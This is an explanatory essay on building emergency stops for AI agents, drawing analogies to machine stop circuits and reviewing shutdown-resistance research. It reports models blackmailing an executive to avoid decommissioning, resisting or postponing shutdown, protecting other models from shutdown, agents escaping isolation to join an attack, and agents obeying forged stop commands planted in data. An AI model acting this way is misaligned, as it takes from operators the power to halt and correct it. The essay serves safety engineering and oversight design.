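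Perez describes an Anthropic study that used a simulated company to test the human decision to stop an agent. Leading models threatened with decommissioning blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to tempt the models into blackmail, so the figures do not predict how agents behave in ordinary work. A press cannot intimidate its operator, but a foreman can, and the remedy is similar for agents. More than one person should be able to order the stop, using records that the agent cannot edit.

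### What models did in shutdown experiments

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether current models interfere with a stop. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers specified that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when they wrote that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Perez adds that most models resisted more when the researchers moved the command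 to the system prompt, the standing instructions where a developer would naturally put a stop rule.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, offers a different explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, based on a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and nobody had told it which came first.

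| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| a shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| complying takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| the same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs. The first figure is low partly because looking around before complying counted as a failure. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in 500 runs. They did the same under the original wording when the shutdown came after they had finished their work. Google DeepMind concludes that unclear priorities explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, but does not rule out such a drive.

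A critic replying to the post argued that the models may still recognise that avoiding shutdown helps them reach their goals, but give explicit instructions more weight. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that in Palisade's updated tests, models resisted more often after reading "you will never run again". Google's models complied even when threatened with replacement, but only after the researchers had clarified which instructions took priority.

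The dispute matters less for the design of a stop than it might seem, because on either reading compliance depended on somebody wording the priority correctly beforehand. Google's team found its wording after watching the models fail, whereas an emergency stop button needs no such instruction. Even 1,000 compliant runs only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3% in that one setting, and the team does not claim that its instructions would work in other settings.

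In *ShutdownMod*, a newer experiment on more ordinary work, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests at different points in recordings of software tasks and asked seven current models to respond. The models could check a digital signature on the request to see whether it came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on a third set. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the third set.

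These rates are far below Palisade's, but both the models and the tests differ, so the drop does not show that models have become more obedient. Biyani and colleagues also note that their method cannot detect an agent that persuades its operator never to ask it to stop. Their program blocked the commands that models proposed, so a model's agreement to stop did not end any running process.

### Copies, accounts and queued jobs

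Cutting the power to a press stops everything the press does. But an AI agent may have started other agents, opened accounts with several companies and scheduled jobs for the next day, and all of these can continue after it stops. In *Human Control*, shutdown counts as complete only when the agent and any subagents have shut down.

Perez distinguishes four types of interruption, including simple, sequenced and networked stops. A simple stop, as on an escalator, takes effect at one point, and anybody who sees the danger can judge it. A sequenced stop follows a set order because an abrupt halt is itself dangerous, as in a chemical plant. A networked stop has effects beyond the place where somebody starts it. When a train halts, controllers have to account for the trains behind it, which the passenger who raised the alarm knows nothing about.

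Perez describes stopping AI agents as distributed because none of the firms involved can halt the whole system. The agent may also try to get around the stop. He does not strictly rank the types of stop by difficulty, and a railway stop may be harder than a plant shutdown in one respect and easier in another.

The Hugging Face break-in fits this description. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez goes a little far in treating the incident as proof that agents now resist interruption outside the laboratory, since the investigators he cites thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. Their escape from containment is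 serious, but Perez does not describe them defying a stop command.

Machinery has a milder form of the same problem. Compressed air or a raised weight can move a machine after the motor has lost power, and a production line may have several power supplies. Designers therefore find every energy source in advance. An agent's designer can do something similar because, as Perez points out, a model only produces output. A conventional program has to carry out that output, and somebody controls what the program may do. If every copy works through the same account, closing that account stops all of them.

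Without such a common point, the operator has to find each copy. If an agent has started twenty copies and the operator has a 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one keeps running is about 18%. A better design gives each copy a permission that expires after a few minutes unless the operator's system renews it. To stop them all, the operator ends the renewals, and even copies that nobody knows about lose their access. Machine stop circuits use the same idea when they treat a lost signal as a stop.

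Even this does not stop a payment that a bank has already scheduled. Perez writes that a clean stop must close each scheduled task and each instruction already sent. Closing them requires a list, which a program outside the agent should keep.

Of all the differences, this one weakens the outside channel most, because the channel covers only what its designer connected to it. It also weakens the obedient model, which can stop itself but not a copy that never receives the command. An agent might shut down the copies it has started, but operators should not count on it. tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, a Croatian news report on a study from two Californian universities, says that all seven models tested often protected another model instead of carrying out a task that would shut that model down.

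### Work that is unsafe to leave half done

A stopped lathe seldom hurts anybody, but an agent that stops while changing a company's firewall might leave the network open to attackers. If it stops while moving a clinic's appointments to a new system, half the patients may be missing from both the old list and the new one.

A stop can also come too late to restore a safe state. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and so shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent ends the diversion, but the plants need days to recover.

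Stopping is not always safe for machines either. Drilling heads and walking robots, for example, need a safe state that their designers have to create in advance. Software offers good tools for this. A database can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. Suppose an agent updates 10,000 records at 50 a second. Without transactions, a stop at any point during those 200 seconds can leave the data inconsistent. If each batch of 100 records is a transaction, a stop interrupts at most two seconds of work, and the database discards the unfinished batch without the agent's help.

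Deletions, payments and emails are harder to undo. A program outside the agent can hold them for a few minutes before they take effect, so that a stop cancels any still waiting. Perez cites a survey in which many agents lacked such safeguards. Benavoli and colleagues give the stop command absolute priority, but this also depends on such safeguards, because it works only if "the surrounding infrastructure" can bring the system to a safe state.

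Half-finished work can be dangerous, which is a reason not to rely on an outside channel that can only cut an agent off at once. But it does not justify letting the model decide when to stop. In the ShutdownMod trials, models often gave unfinished work as their reason for continuing, although an unsubmitted bug fix would have harmed nobody. Kimi K3 confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine but postponed it because it had not yet submitted its completed fix. On one set of tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply with 1.6% of requests near the start of the work and 6.1% near the end. When warned that they had nearly used up their budget and ordered to stop, some models took this as a reason to work faster.

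A model that obeys a stop command can still clean up before an outside timer ends the program. If the timer runs out before the model finishes, the result is the same as an abrupt stop, so the designer has to keep each step short enough to finish in time.

### Forged stop commands

A written "stop" can be ambiguous in ways that a button press cannot, and a stranger can forge one to disrupt the agent's work. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave a stranger its administrative privileges after he changed his display name to match the owner's.

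Biyani and colleagues tested for both mistakes, ignoring a real command and obeying a planted one. The table shows their results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For the last column, the researchers hid a shutdown request in data that the agent read while working, so the agent should have ignored it.

| Model | Failed to obey a real request, signature check available | Failed to obey a real request, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
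|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that obeyed real stop requests most reliably were mostly also the easiest to stop with a planted one. Six of the seven models obeyed real requests more often when the check was available. The signature may not explain the whole improvement, because the instructions for the check also told the models that a trusted operator might send such a request, and similar clarity helped in Google's experiment. The test of planted requests used small samples, and it ran without the check, so it doesn't measure how well signatures protect against forgery.

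Checking who sent a stop command does not break the override rule. The rule forbids the machine from weighing whether a stop is worthwhile, while a signature check only establishes whether a stop command has arrived at all, which every stop circuit must do in some form. A crane's radio receiver, for example, has to distinguish its own control station from all the others on the site. On a factory floor, the walls and gate reduce the need for such a check because they keep most strangers away from the button.

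But the crane stops if its receiver cannot recognise its station, whereas an agent keeps running if its program cannot verify a stop command. An expired key or a forgotten password can therefore block a real stop. A signature check shares this drawback with any other filter on a stop button, even though it does not judge whether the stop is justified. An engineer should count those failures when deciding whether the check is worthwhile.

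Permissions that expire unless renewed avoid much of the problem. The operator stops the agent by not renewing them, so there is no stop command to forge. If the operator loses the key needed for renewal, the agent stops instead of continuing to run. An attacker could still block the renewals and make the agent stop needlessly.

Pausing first and asking afterwards is the remedy for mistaken commands, but it can waste a lot of time if strangers can trigger it. A thousand forged commands a day, each causing a ten-second pause, would stop work for nearly three hours. The program should therefore pause only for commands that arrive through the operator's own controls, never for text the agent finds in a file or on a web page.

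The model should not do the checking itself. In the ShutdownMod trials, a controller verified the signature, but the model chose whether to request the check and whether to stop afterwards. In the recorded developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the controller had confirmed the request was genuine. If the program that verifies the signature also ends the agent, the model has nothing left to decide once a command is confirmed.

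Forged commands are therefore a more serious problem for a model trained to obey text than for a channel outside the model, which can accept commands from a single place. The people who run that channel still have to protect its keys and passwords from theft without locking out their owners.

### Who may stop an agent

Anybody within reach may press a factory's emergency stop, but the same rule would not work for a service with a million users. If each person who can reach a stop button pressed it needlessly once in ten years, a workshop with 50 people would have five needless stops a year. A service that any of its million users could halt for everybody would have about 270 a day, not counting sabotage.

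Each of those stops would also cause more disruption. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Perez writes that the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored general access to the public model on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. The order was an export control, not an emergency stop, but it shows that when the only available stop is too broad, people it was not aimed at lose access too.

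A restricted stop can also fail. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. An escalator would have a red button the child could press. The oven's maker can fit an ordinary off switch that cuts the heat whatever the agent does, because the danger comes from a physical machine and the rule for machines still works there.

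In a purely digital service, designers can let each person stop only the part that affects them. Each user could halt their own agent without a confirmation prompt and without affecting anyone else. Halting the whole service could require two of the provider's employees, on call at all hours. Misuse is easier to trace than on an escalator because the system records who is logged in, although someone using a stolen password would still escape blame.

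Open access is therefore a problem for both kinds of exemption. A model that stopped for anyone who messaged it would be easy to sabotage, and an outside channel that let anyone halt everyone's agents would be worse. But restricting access to either can keep the person who first sees the harm from stopping the agent.

Hugging Face, though an outsider, could block the agents without anyone's permission because they were attacking its own systems. If an agent is spreading false claims about a person on somebody else's website, that person can only ask the website's operator, the deployer or the provider to act, and the agent keeps running until one of them does.
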